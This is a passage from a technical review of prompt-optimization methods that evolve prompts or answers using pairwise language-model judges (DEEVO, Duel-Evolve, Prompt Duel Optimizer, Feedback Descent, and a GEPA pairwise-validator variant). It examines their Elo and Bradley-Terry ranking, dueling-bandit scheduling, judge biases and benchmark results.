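| "Think step by step" | 74.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| BRIDGE (expert-style reasoning) | 68.6 | 84.3 | – |
| Promptbreeder | 49.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| SPO | 77.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| DEEVO | 83.7 | 97.0 | – |

The ABCD result is the best evidence that DEEVO works. It averages three runs, and the scoring used known answers instead of a judge's opinion. DEEVO gained 15 points over no optimization and 6 over SPO. But a simple instruction to think step by step already gained 6 points over no optimization. Nair and colleagues do not report how the ten starting prompts scored, so some of them may have beaten the unoptimized prompt before evolution began.

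They also take DEEVO's lead over Promptbreeder as a sign that Elo can replace a fitness function based on correct answers, but the lead is weak evidence for this. Promptbreeder had access to correct answers and still finished 19 points below the unoptimized prompt, so it was probably badly configured for this task.

The Navigate comparison has a more serious problem. Nair and colleagues state that every method ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet four of their baseline scores match the earlier GPT-4o-mini scores to the decimal. Separate runs on another model would almost never reproduce all four, so the numbers probably came from the SPO paper. If so, the table compares DEEVO on one model with SPO on another. Nair and colleagues also report that DEEVO differs significantly from every other method on Navigate, although it is 0.2 points behind SPO. That gap is less than one question on the 200-question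 test set that Xiang and colleagues used.

SPO's gain on Navigate does not appear with every model. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) reran SPO with Llama 3.3 70B in every role, and it scored 87.4 percent, compared with 87.8 for a step-by-step instruction. Newer models leave so little room for improvement that Navigate can no longer distinguish between good methods. In *UPA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SPO's prompts scored between 98.5 and 99.8 percent on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

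### Replacing the debate with a single verdict

Nair and colleagues also ran DEEVO on ABCD with an ordinary judge that compares the two replies in a single call. Accuracy fell from 83.7 to 74.1 percent, so the evolutionary search did no better than a simple instruction to think step by step, which reached 74.5 percent.

The experiment does not establish that debate helps by producing better verdicts, because removing the debate also removes the transcript that guides crossover. MADE's results on charts showed that such written feedback can matter a great deal. To separate the two effects, a developer could keep using the transcripts to write child prompts but choose the winners by coin toss. If accuracy stayed near 84 percent, the improvement would be coming mostly from the rewriting rather than from selection.

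A debated match also takes eleven calls before crossover, while a single-pass match takes three. About the same number of calls would allow single-pass verdicts on three or four different inputs, which would reduce the chance that a lucky input decides the match. The paper does not compare this option with debate.

Other work suggests that a single-pass judge can guide a search when it sees more evidence. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), GPT-5 compares two prompts' answers to 50 questions at once, chooses the better set and describes what is wrong with the other. A second call then rewrites the losing prompt. On six of nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o answering the questions, the search did about as well without correct answers as with them, although the program used a labelled validation set to choose the final prompt. PrefPO also has a stronger judge than DEEVO, so the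 larger number of questions may not fully explain its results.

DEEVO's results also depend on the model that does the debating and rewriting. Accuracy on ABCD was 78.6 percent with Llama 3 70B and 76.5 percent with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. With Haiku, DEEVO beat Promptbreeder but fell short of SPO's 77.3 percent. This only partly supports Nair and colleagues' claim that DEEVO with a small model beats other optimization methods using stronger ones.

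### Win rates on writing, roleplay and humanities

For tasks without correct answers, Nair and colleagues used three MT-Bench categories. Each has ten tasks, five for evolving prompts and five for testing. A language-model judge compared DEEVO's replies with those of SPO and of DEEVO without debate. The table shows how often DEEVO won when each model was used for every step.

| Model | Opponent | Writing | Roleplay | Humanities |
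|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SPO | 81.7% | 76% | 81.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DEEVO without debate | 88.3% | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | SPO | 85% | 75% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | DEEVO without debate | 85% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | SPO | 81.7% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | DEEVO without debate | 95% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

Each figure is the average of three runs of 20 comparisons. If all 60 comparisons were independent, a win rate of 81.7 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 89 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only five test tasks and the models answered at temperature 0, so many comparisons probably involve nearly identical pairs of replies.

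DEEVO's reply came first in half of the comparisons. The paper justifies this design by citing position bias and length bias, but swapping the order doesn't correct for length bias. The evolved writing prompt asks for rich sensory detail, and the humanities prompt asks for statistics, historical examples, several viewpoints and guidance for different groups, all of which are likely to lengthen replies. The paper doesn't report reply lengths or any human votes, and people might prefer DEEVO's replies less often than the judge did.

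DEEVO beat its version without debate more often than it beat SPO in seven of the nine combinations of model and category, and equally often in the other two. The version without debate also scored below SPO on ABCD. Both tests suggest that SPO's simpler search works better with an ordinary pairwise judge than DEEVO's does.

### Why Elo rises even with random verdicts

Nair and colleagues plot the average and highest Elo ratings on ABCD over five generations. Both tend to rise, which they interpret as improvement in the prompts. But the average would rise even if every verdict were random.

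Suppose ten prompts start at 1000 and K is 32. After one match each, the five winners have 1016 points and the five losers have 984. The average is still 1000, because the winner of a match gains exactly what the loser gives up. The program then drops the losers and adds five children at 1000. The new average is

(5 × 1016 + 5 × 1000) / 10 = 1008

The calculation does not consider whether the better prompts won. The average rises because the program has replaced the low ratings with 1000s.

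The same thing happens in the next generation. If the program again keeps the five highest-rated prompts and adds five children, the average rating ends up between 1008.4 and 1015.6, whatever the pairings and verdicts. If coin tosses decided the matches, the expected average would be 1012. The highest rating would rise from 1016 to about 1031 unless every earlier winner lost its second match, which would happen less than once in 200 runs with coin tosses.

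Nair and colleagues also report that accuracy has a correlation of 0.137 with average Elo and 0.156 with maximum Elo. Both correlations are statistically significant, but their squares are only about 2 percent. They are point-biserial correlations, which relate a number to a yes-or-no outcome, in this case presumably whether a prompt's answer to a single question was correct. Such correlations are often small because correctness depends so much on the difficulty of the question. If half the answers came from prompts that were right 83 percent of the time and half from prompts that were right 70 percent of the time, the correlation would be about 0.15. The reported values are therefore compatible with a useful difference in accuracy.

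However, the difference may not come from the verdicts. The average and maximum Elo describe a whole generation, and both tend to rise over time. If a capable model improves the prompts each time it rewrites them, later generations will have higher ratings and higher accuracy even if the winners are random. The same objection applies to the graph for Navigate, where the top prompt's rating and F1 score rise together over five generations.

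A better test is to rank a fixed set of prompts whose accuracy is already known. Wu and colleagues did this with 20 prompts per task, comparing a Llama 3.3 70B judge with an artificial judge that always chose the more accurate prompt. The artificial judge found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama judging, the leading prompt was on average the second or third most accurate on two tasks, but only the sixth to eighth most accurate on a task about geometric shapes. On that task, Llama was barely better than chance at telling which of two different answers was correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better. The same test on DEEVO's prompts would show how well debate ranks them, because neither rewriting prompts nor removing losers could affect the result.

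### How DEEVO ranks prompts that have not played

Child prompts all start with an Elo rating of 1000 and enter no debates before selection. Nair and colleagues write that the reserved places go to the highest-rated children, but at that point the children's ratings are all equal. If there are five children for three reserved places, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

Filling the remaining seven places also requires arbitrary choices. According to the method's description, these places go to the highest-rated prompts of any age. After the first generation, the five winners at 1016 take five of them, and two untested children at 1000 take the rest, ahead of the five losers at 984. In the pseudocode, only older prompts can take these places, so the program would have to choose two of the five losers, which are also tied. The paper gives neither the quota's size nor the value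 of K, so the actual number of arbitrary choices is unknown.

The quota keeps new prompts in the population but does little to help them get chosen at the end, because older prompts have had more matches in which to raise their ratings. A starting prompt that wins all five matches against opponents rated 1000 finishes at about 1073. A child from the fourth generation plays only once and cannot get much above 1016, however good it is. Children from the fifth and last generation never play, so the program can return one only if no prompt that has played finishes above 1000.

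A final tournament would fix this. After the search, Peng and colleagues' program keeps five promising prompts, compares every pair on ten questions in both orders, and picks the best with a Bradley-Terry fit. The comparisons take 200 judge calls. When they skipped the tournament and chose the prompt with the highest win rate against its parent, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.3 to 64.7 percent. DEEVO might lose less accuracy by skipping it, because its Elo ratings combine results against several opponents, but those ratings are also based on very few matches.

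### Cost, drifting criteria and stopping

Nair and colleagues acknowledge that DEEVO's cost grows in proportion to the population, the number of generations and the length of the debates. They argue that the cost is insignificant compared with paying people to write prompts, but give no figures. SPO is the more relevant comparison, and it needs about a quarter as many calls as DEEVO.

They also warn that the debaters develop their own criteria, which may not match what a business wants. Since each debate starts afresh, the criteria could also change between matches, for example from structure to warmth. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the debaters and the judge written criteria, as Singhal and colleagues do for PrefPO's judge. PrefPO's judge also sees only the answers, not the prompts, so a prompt cannot win by describing qualities that its answers lack.

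The third limitation is that DEEVO has no rule for when to stop. It could run indefinitely while making tiny improvements, and a developer can't rely on the ratings to decide when to stop it, because they can keep rising after the prompts have stopped getting better. Comparing each new leader with the original prompt doesn't help much either. When Peng and colleagues used the original prompt as the opponent throughout their search, most revised prompts beat it easily, and average accuracy fell by 3.4 points. It is more informative to compare the current leader with one saved from an earlier generation, using a large set of new messages and preferably human votes or known answers. If the current leader no longer wins clearly, further generations are probably not worth running.

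## Duel-Evolve: deciding which candidates to compare next

DEEVO pairs its prompts at random, so a weak prompt gets as many debates as a promising one for as long as it stays in the population. Duel-Evolve, a method from February 2026, uses earlier verdicts to choose the next matches. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it in *DUEL-EVOLVE* to evolve answers to single math and programming questions, not chatbots. The search starts again for every question and produces an answer rather than a prompt or model that could help with the next one. One language model both writes the answers and judges them. Its method of choosing matches would also work for chatbots, although each match would take more computation.

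### Why not compare every pair?

A population of n candidates contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Duel-Evolve keeps up to 200 candidates at once, which form 19,900 pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes 39,800 model calls, before any repeats to average out random errors. On math questions, Duel-Evolve also writes 12 new answers per generation for 150 generations, and these 1,800 answers form 1.6 million pairs.

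Most of those comparisons would be wasted, because a developer who wants the best candidate doesn't need to know whether the 150th is better than the 151st. But if she compares only the apparent leaders, a good candidate that loses its first comparison by chance is never compared again.

### Dueling bandits and Thompson sampling

Statisticians study this trade-off with an imaginary row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payout rates the player doesn't know. The player can keep using the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try others that may be better (exploration). In a dueling bandit, the player picks two machines at a time and learns only which did better. A pairwise judge provides the same kind of information about candidates.

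Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, distinguish two goals. One is to minimize regret, the total loss from choosing machines that are not the best. This suits a website that learns from real users, because every bad choice affects one of them. The other is to identify the best machine in as few comparisons as possible. This is closer to what an evolutionary search needs, because comparing two bad candidates in a test harms nobody.

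Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to balance exploration and exploitation. For each slot machine, the program keeps a probability for each plausible payout rate. On every turn, it draws one rate for each machine according to these probabilities, plays the machine with the highest draw, and updates that machine's probabilities based on the result.

Suppose prompt A has passed three of four tests, prompt B is untested, and the program began by treating all pass rates as equally likely. B's draw is higher than A's one time in three, so B gets a third of the next tests. If B then fails eight of its first ten tests, its share falls to about 4 percent. An uncertain candidate sometimes gets a high draw, so the program needs no separate rule for exploration.

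In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) extended the idea to duels by making two independent sets of draws, one for each contestant. They proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of duels. Their method is meant to eventually compare the best machine with itself, which gives no new information but adds no regret. The proof assumes a fixed list of machines, so it does not cover Duel-Evolve, which keeps adding candidates and uses only an approximate version of the method.

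### Estimating strengths from a few duels

Duel-Evolve gives each candidate a Bradley-Terry strength and starts from a prior belief that strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose A and B meet four times and A wins three. Without a prior, the best-fitting gap in strength is again ln 3, or about 1.10. If the prior has a variance of 1, the program instead looks for the strengths that maximize

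3 ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d) − (s_A² + s_B²)/2

Here d = s_A − s_B, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is A's chance of winning. The first two terms measure how well the strengths explain the verdicts, and the last penalizes strengths far from zero. The prior treats both candidates alike, so the best solution has s_A = d/2 and s_B = −d/2, and the penalty becomes d²/4. The maximum is where the slope is zero:

3 − 4σ(d) = d/2

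At d = 1.10, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.55, so the gap d must be smaller. At d = 0.68, both sides are about 0.34. A's strength is therefore 0.34, B's is −0.34, and A's predicted chance of winning is 66 percent instead of 75 percent.

The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. If A wins 30 of 40 duels, the gap is 1.03. If A wins four of four, the gap is finite, at 1.48.

The program also estimates the uncertainty in each strength with a bell curve that matches the formula's curvature near its maximum. After the four duels, A and B each have a standard deviation of about 0.73. An untested candidate has a strength of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the program draws a random strength for each candidate from its bell curve, B's is higher than A's 25 percent of the time, and the untested candidate's is higher than A's 39 percent of the time.

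These figures treat the errors in A's and B's estimated strengths as unrelated, although both estimates come from the same four duels. Accounting for their connection would put B ahead in only 21 percent of draws. Duel-Evolve uses the simpler calculation, so it explores slightly more than the evidence warrants.

### The Duel-Evolve loop

The program begins with several independent answers to the question and then repeats five steps.

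1. It fits the strengths and their uncertainties to all the verdicts so far.
2. It sets aside candidates that are confidently worse than the best.
3. It draws a plausible strength for each remaining candidate, ranks the candidates by their draws, and pairs those at the top.
4. The judge compares each pair.
5. The program selects parents, and the model writes new answers based on them.

At the end, the program returns the answer with the highest estimated strength.

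In the second step, the program calculates an upper and a lower limit for each candidate's strength and drops any candidate whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit. The width of these limits is adjustable. With limits one standard deviation either side of the estimate, B survives its 3–1 defeat, because its upper limit is 0.39 and A's lower limit is −0.39. If B lost 30 duels out of 40, it would be dropped at that width but would survive with limits of two standard deviations. The fit still includes verdicts on dropped candidates, because they provide information about those candidates' opponents.

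The program chooses some of the parents through further random draws, in which strong candidates are the most likely to be picked. The rest are recent answers with uncertain strengths, which the program also puts into the next round of matches. DEEVO, by contrast, applies selection to new prompts before they have been in any matches.

For math questions, the model gets six parents with their estimated strengths and reasoning, and is told to look for their mistakes before writing a better answer. For programming questions, it gets five parents. The programming prompt printed in the paper leaves out the strengths but includes the judge's reasons for a recent win and loss, along with short notes the model has written for later attempts. The model often wrote the same program twice, so Karlekar and colleagues removed duplicates and raised the temperature to get more variety.

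### What happens to contradictory verdicts

The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If it picks the same winner both times, the program records one win. Otherwise, including when the judge declares a tie, the program discards the result.

This rule increases the number of calls needed for each usable result. A judge that contradicted itself on 35 percent of pairs, as GPT-4 did with similar answers in 2023, would need 3.1 calls per usable result. If the better of two candidates wins 55 percent of single verdicts and the errors are random, the two verdicts disagree about half the time, so each usable result takes about four calls. With a position bias as strong as Xu and colleagues measured in Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would take about six.

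The rule can also make close candidates look further apart than they are. Suppose A and B meet ten times. A wins three matches in both orders, B wins one in both orders, and the judge contradicts itself in the other six. Those six contradictions are evidence that the candidates are close, but Duel-Evolve ignores them and counts three wins out of four for A. With the prior used above, the gap is 0.68. If each contradiction instead gave both candidates half a point, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe for ties, A would have six points out of ten and the gap would be 0.34.

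If A wins a single verdict with probability p, it wins both verdicts with probability p² and loses both with probability (1 − p)². Its odds among the results that the program keeps are therefore p²/(1 − p)², the square of the original odds. This exaggeration doubles the gap in Bradley-Terry strength, so a candidate that wins 55 percent of single verdicts appears to win about 60 percent.

Discarding contradictions doubles every gap between strengths, so the candidates stay in the same order. But the strengths no longer predict how often one candidate would beat another in a single comparison, and the writing model may treat a trivial lead as a meaningful one. The program may also waste calls on the same pair, because a discarded contradiction leaves both strengths as uncertain as before and the next draws could easily match the same two candidates again. Giving each candidate half a point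 would record that they are close and reduce the uncertainty.

### Feedback Descent: keeping one candidate

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) avoids having to choose which candidates to compare by keeping a single incumbent. In each round, a model writes a challenger, an evaluator compares it with the incumbent, and the winner is the incumbent for the next round. This requires only one comparison per challenger.

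SPO, one of DEEVO's rivals, also keeps one best prompt. Feedback Descent adds a growing record of critiques, including critiques of challengers that lost. The model reads this record before writing the next challenger.

When only the winner of each comparison is kept, one wrong verdict can permanently remove the better candidate. When Lee, Boen and Finn use a language model as the judge, they require it to pick the same winner in both presentation orders, and they discard the challenger if three attempts produce no consistent winner. If the judge's errors are random and the incumbent would win 60 percent of single verdicts, this lowers the chance of a wrong replacement from 40 to 27 percent. In Duel-Evolve, a better candidate that loses a match usually stays in the pool and can recover.

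*Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) provides some evidence that keeping alternatives helps. It compares two ways of improving prompts for database queries. One always revises the latest prompt, and the other can return to an earlier prompt that scored higher. Being able to go back improved the average result by 2.4 percent. The gain over Feedback Descent might be smaller, because Feedback Descent already keeps the old candidate when the new one loses.

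Lee, Boen and Finn used a language-model judge in only one of their three experiments. In that experiment, a model drew pictures by writing code, and GPT-5-mini compared them on criteria such as realism or the style of a retro arcade game. After five rounds, the evolved pictures won at least 80 percent of comparisons in 19 of 20 combinations of subject and style, even though the rival pictures came from a model that had seen the judge's criteria. These win rates measure how well the search satisfied the judge, not whether people preferred the pictures.

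The other two experiments evolved prompts and molecules, with winners determined by known answers or calculated scores. The molecule experiment shows how much the critiques contributed. The table gives the average predicted strength of the molecules' binding to six proteins, adjusted for how drug-like the molecules were.

| Information given to the writing model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critiques of earlier attempts | 9.91 |
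| Only whether the new molecule won | 8.17 |
| None (independent attempts) | 8.13 |
| Critiques shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Attempts guided only by which molecule won were hardly better than independent attempts, even though a reliable calculation decided the winner. But the critiques included chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, which is more outside information than a chatbot judge could provide from reading two replies.

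### Results on math and programming

Karlekar and colleagues tested Duel-Evolve on multiple-choice problems from MathBench and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In both, an open Google model wrote and judged the answers, but its judgments were not used to measure the final accuracy.

| | MathBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Reasoning and one of four options | Python program |
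| Writer and judge | Gemma-3-4b | Gemma-3-27b |
| Questions | 150 | 99 |
| Generations | 150 | 200 |
| New answers per generation | 12 | 40 |
| Final check | Known answers | Hidden tests |
| Final accuracy | 94.0% | 37.4% |

On MathBench, accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent in the first ten generations and reached 94 percent by generation 64. Final accuracy was 98 percent on middle-school problems and 92 percent on both high-school and college problems. The paper gives the lead over the strongest baseline as 20 points in the abstract and 22 in the results section, which puts that baseline at 74 or 72 percent. Either lead is too large to be due to chance, even with only 150 questions.

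The judge on MathBench had to choose the answer with the most convincing reasoning, without access to the correct option. The high accuracy shows that convincing reasoning was a useful proxy for correctness on these problems. But Karlekar and colleagues warn that the search would amplify any systematic preference the judge has for confident answers over correct ones.

LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence for selection by a judge alone, because the programs also ran on one to four public tests per problem, and both the judge and the writing model received the results. Passing these tests did not guarantee success, since a program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test, and half the problems had 25 or more. All the iterative methods compared had access to the public tests, so this feedback did not give Duel-Evolve an unfair advantage.

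The baselines included a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning, a few solved examples in the prompt, and a majority vote over several answers. There were three stronger rivals:

- Best-of-N writes independent answers and ranks them with the same kind of judge and Bradley-Terry fit as Duel-Evolve.
- Feedback Descent improves one incumbent answer at a time.
- GEPA uses known answers or test results to evolve a system prompt.

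Feedback Descent was the best baseline on MathBench. On LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve beat Feedback Descent and GEPA by more than 12 points, but neither of those two methods did better than Best-of-N. Ranking independent programs was therefore already effective on LiveCodeBench, and the 12-point lead does not measure how much evolution added to that ranking.

The comparison with GEPA is also uneven, because Duel-Evolve can make 1,800 attempts at each math question, whereas GEPA has to find one prompt that works for all of them. GEPA's final MathBench prompt included the rules of the dice game craps, presumably because a training question involved the game, but that kind of detail doesn't help with most other questions.

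Comparing methods by generation gives Duel-Evolve another advantage, since it produces 12 or 40 answers per generation while Feedback Descent produces one. Oved and colleagues object to a similar problem in other evolutionary experiments. On MathBench, Duel-Evolve still leads when the number of answers is roughly matched. It reaches 90 percent accuracy after ten generations, or 120 new answers, while Feedback Descent reaches at most 74 percent in 150 rounds. But Duel-Evolve's prompts contain six parents and its judge evaluates every pair twice, so a comparison at equal tokens could still narrow the gap.

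On LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve was ahead of the other iterative methods by the fifth generation, when it had produced up to 200 programs per problem. Feedback Descent had produced about five by then, so much of Duel-Evolve's early lead may come from making more attempts.

Karlekar and colleagues also had to write their own version of Feedback Descent because its code was not public. Their version showed the writing model only the last 15 attempts and judged each pair in one order, whereas the original keeps all its critiques and its language-model judge compares each pair in both orders. Both changes save calls but may have weakened the baseline.

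Duel-Evolve's results support using pairwise verdicts to evolve a pool of candidates. They do not show how much of the gain comes from choosing matches well, because the experiments did not include a version that paired candidates at random.

### Prompt Duel Optimizer: ranking whole prompts

Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer provides that comparison and is closer to a contest between chatbots. Each candidate is a prompt that has to work on many inputs, and each duel compares two prompts' answers to the same input. In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the duels.

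The program estimates a separate win rate for every pair of prompts instead of one strength per prompt. If A wins three of four duels against B, A is the better prompt in 81 percent of random draws from the plausible win rates. The program then ranks prompts by their Copeland score, the number of rivals each one beats more than half the time. It breaks ties for the highest score by picking the prompt with the best average win rate.

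To choose the next duel, the program first excludes prompts that are unlikely to have the highest Copeland score. It draws a win rate for each pair and selects the remaining prompt that beats the most rivals in those draws. It then makes new draws to select an opponent from the rivals that this prompt has not yet clearly beaten, which favors rivals with a good chance of beating it.

Unlike single strengths, separate win rates can represent a cycle. But a verdict on one pair then gives no information about any other pair, and fifty prompts have 1,225 win rates, compared with 50 strengths.

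Copeland scores also don't reflect how large each win is. Suppose P beats each of nine rivals 51 percent of the time. One rival, Q, always beats the other eight and beats P 49 percent of the time. P has the higher Copeland score, but its average win rate is 51 percent and Q's is 94 percent. Most developers would prefer Q. Wu and Liu use a similar example and note that average wins may be a better standard in such a case.

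Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice of duels matters on MS MARCO, a set of real search questions with human-written answers. Starting from 50 prompts, they compared Double Thompson Sampling with random pairing, using the same number of judge calls for each. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the human-written ones.

| Question type | Random, 5 rounds | Random, 15 rounds | Thompson, 5 rounds | Thompson, 15 rounds |
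|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 4.40 | 4.48 | 4.52 | 4.61 |
| Entity | 4.36 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.48 |
| Numeric | 3.89 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.11 |
| Location | 4.20 | 4.33 | 4.32 | 4.45 |

On three of the four question types, five rounds of Thompson sampling did about as well as or better than 15 rounds of random pairing, with far fewer judge calls. The difference in final quality was only 0.04 to 0.13 points. Thompson sampling also did better than methods that choose duels by calculating confidence limits. Wu and colleagues suggest that those methods use too many of a limited number of judge calls to separate near-ties, while Thompson sampling's random draws keep several strong prompts in the comparisons.

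Llama 3.3 had also guided the search, so its final scores could favour the selected prompts. To check this, Wu and colleagues had four other models score answers to the description questions, produced with ten of the Prompt Duel Optimizer's prompts and ten of SPO's. All four scored the Prompt Duel Optimizer's prompts higher, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Ten volunteers also compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87 percent of them agreed with Llama about which was better. These checks support the method's lead over SPO but do not test the smaller gain from choosing duels well.

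BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks with known answers, so the evidence from it does not depend on a judge's scores. The Prompt Duel Optimizer had the highest accuracy among methods that don't use labels on 13 of 16 tasks, averaged over ten runs. Some leads were large, such as 94.2 percent against 86.1 percent on puzzles about who is lying, but on at least five of the 13 tasks the lead was one percentage point or less.

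Better scheduling could not make up for a poor judge. On the geometric shapes task, the prompt with the highest Copeland score was 59.8 percent accurate. When Wu and colleagues used known answers to choose the final prompt from the same pool, accuracy rose to 71.2 percent. The search had found better prompts, but the judge failed to identify them.

The Prompt Duel Optimizer shows each pair to the judge once, in random order, so a verdict takes half as many judge calls as in Duel-Evolve. When both prompts produced the same answer, the judge had to compare their reasoning, and these verdicts were less reliable than its choices between different answers. Wu and colleagues therefore tested giving them less weight, counting each as 0.7 of a win for the preferred prompt and 0.3 for the other. This often led to steadier progress than counting a full win.

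These experiments covered only single questions, and Wu and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. In a five-turn conversation, each of the two chatbots has to write five replies before the judge can compare them. Judging the conversations in both orders adds two calls, for a total of 12, not counting any used to simulate the user. A badly chosen match would therefore waste far more calls than in Duel-Evolve, where the answers already exist and a match takes only two.

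## A pairwise judge as the gate in existing evolution systems

DEEVO, Duel-Evolve and the Prompt Duel Optimizer build a whole search around a pairwise judge. A developer whose existing evolution system runs on labelled examples may prefer to change only one step. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, which researchers at Accenture published in July 2026, changes the gate, the step that accepts or rejects each new child. The researchers put a judge, which they call a pairwise validator, into three existing systems: GEPA, which evolves prompts, and ADRS and ShinkaEvolve, which evolve programs.

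### How GEPA accepts a changed prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves the prompts of systems that may call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and once to answer the question. Every example has a label, which is a known answer or other data that a program can use to calculate a score. Each round has five steps.

1. The program picks a parent from the pool of accepted candidates.
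2. It runs the parent on three training examples, scores the results and collects written feedback, such as a list of documents that the search missed.
3. A model reads the prompt, the results and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The child runs on the same three examples and enters the pool only if its total score is higher than the parent's.
5. The program scores an accepted child on a separate set of validation examples.

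To pick parents, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score on each validation example. It drops candidates that others dominate, then samples from the rest with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each has the top score. A prompt that solves one unusual example can therefore still become a parent. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score. It uses labels in the feedback, the gate, the choice of parents and the final choice.

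A gate with three examples is noisy even when the labels are perfect. Suppose the parent answers 50 percent of all questions correctly, the child answers 60 percent, and their results on each question are independent. The child passes by getting strictly more of the three right, which happens only 44 percent of the time. If the two accuracies are swapped, the worse child still passes 25 percent of the time. According to GEPA's documentation page *Acceptance Criterion*, a developer can also choose to accept equal scores or supply another rule.

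### Three verdicts in place of three scores

In the Accenture version, the judge reads each of the three inputs with the parent's and the child's replies and picks the better reply. The child passes if it wins at least as many verdicts as the parent, which means at least two of the three if there are no ties.

Suppose the child is better and each verdict is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three verdicts are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The child therefore passes with probability 0.784, and a worse child passes with probability 0.216. If the judge's mistakes always occur on all three examples together, for instance because of a bias toward one layout, the better child passes with probability 0.70, the same as with a single verdict.

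Seventy percent is also a demanding assumption, because a better prompt does not give the better reply every time. Suppose a judge always recognizes a correct answer and picks at random when both replies are right or both are wrong. With the 50 percent parent and the 60 percent child from the earlier example, only the child is right on 30 percent of questions, and only the parent is right on 20 percent. The judge picks at random on the other 50 percent, so the child wins 55 percent of verdicts. It then passes the gate 57 percent of the time, while a child that is 10 points worse than its parent passes 43 percent of the time. For this judge to prefer the better prompt's reply 70 percent of the time, the two prompts would have to be 40 percentage points apart. A judge that also recognizes sound reasoning could do better, but the pairwise gate will usually let in more children, both better and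 worse, than GEPA's own gate.

The researchers do not report swapping or randomizing the order of parent and child, and their cost formula allows one judge call per example, which rules out judging each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues measured a 69-to-31 split between positions in Qwen 3 8B, which is also the main judge here. At that split, a child no better than its parent would pass about 77 percent of the time if it were always in the favoured position and 23 percent if it were always in the other.

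Earlier systems took more care over the order in which the judge sees the candidates. Xiang and colleagues randomize the order, and Lee and colleagues check both orders when they use a language-model judge. Both systems also predate the July paper, which states that no earlier system uses a pairwise judge to accept or reject each child. The paper describes Feedback Descent as working outside the evolution loop, although Feedback Descent's comparisons decide which candidate survives each round. Feedback Descent did use labelled accuracy to evolve prompts, but Xiang and colleagues had already evolved prompts with a judge and no labels. The July paper's new contribution is its comparison between a judge and a labelled gate inside the same system.

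### Adaptive Focus and its three rubrics

The first of the two main versions, Adaptive Focus, changes only the gate. GEPA still chooses parents by their labelled validation scores. The judge receives one of three written rubrics:

- Accuracy asks which reply has the better final answer.
- Soundness asks which reply gives the better answer with a clear chain of reasoning.
- Holistic asks which reply is stronger overall, counting correctness, reasoning, completeness, clarity and formatting together.

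With each rubric, the judge still makes one overall choice, rather than checking yes-or-no requirements like those Zhao and colleagues use. The search starts with the accuracy rubric. Every ten rounds, a model looks at the recent decisions and a few replies and picks the rubric for the next ten. Its choice tends to shift toward the holistic rubric as the run goes on.

This is an odd direction for tasks that have a correct answer, since the holistic rubric also gives credit for layout. The model that picks the rubric is given the judge's decisions but not the labelled results, so it has no evidence about which rubric has led to better prompts. The researchers did not test Adaptive Focus with a single fixed rubric, so its advantage over a judge with no rubric could come entirely from having a rubric rather than from switching between them.

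### Soft Elo and the agent's confidence

Soft Elo also avoids using labels to choose parents. Every candidate starts with an Elo rating of 1600. The judge compares each child with its parent and three random members of the pool on the same three training examples, giving 12 verdicts. Each verdict changes both ratings by the usual Elo formula with K = 32, but the program multiplies the change by a factor c.

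The factor c, which lies between 0 and 1, is meant to make uncertain verdicts count for less. But c is the average probability that the agent, the model that answers the questions, gave to the words of its reply in the previous round, so it measures the agent's confidence rather than the judge's. The same value applies to all 12 verdicts, so a clear win and a near-tie in the same round carry equal weight, and a fluent reply to an earlier question can raise the weight of a doubtful verdict on a later one. Plain Elo, a fallback for agents that do not expose these probabilities, sets c to 1 and doubles K to 64.

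Soft Elo also selects parents only weakly. A candidate's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to exp(rating/200). Even with c at its maximum of 1, a child that wins all 12 verdicts against opponents that start at 1600 finishes at about 1746. It is then only about twice as likely to be picked as a candidate still at 1600. In a pool of 100, its chance rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

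The choice of parents greatly affects results in GEPA. With Qwen3-8B on four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues raised the average score by 12.4 points when they chose parents with their usual method, but by only 6.1 points when they always picked the best candidate. GEPA's method depends on knowing which examples each prompt is good at, and Soft Elo loses this information because it reduces each prompt to a single rating.

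### Results by task

The researchers ran GEPA on four tasks other than math:

- HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles.
- IFBench tests precise instructions, such as using a certain word at least three times.
- HoVer, as used here, asks whether evidence supports a claim.
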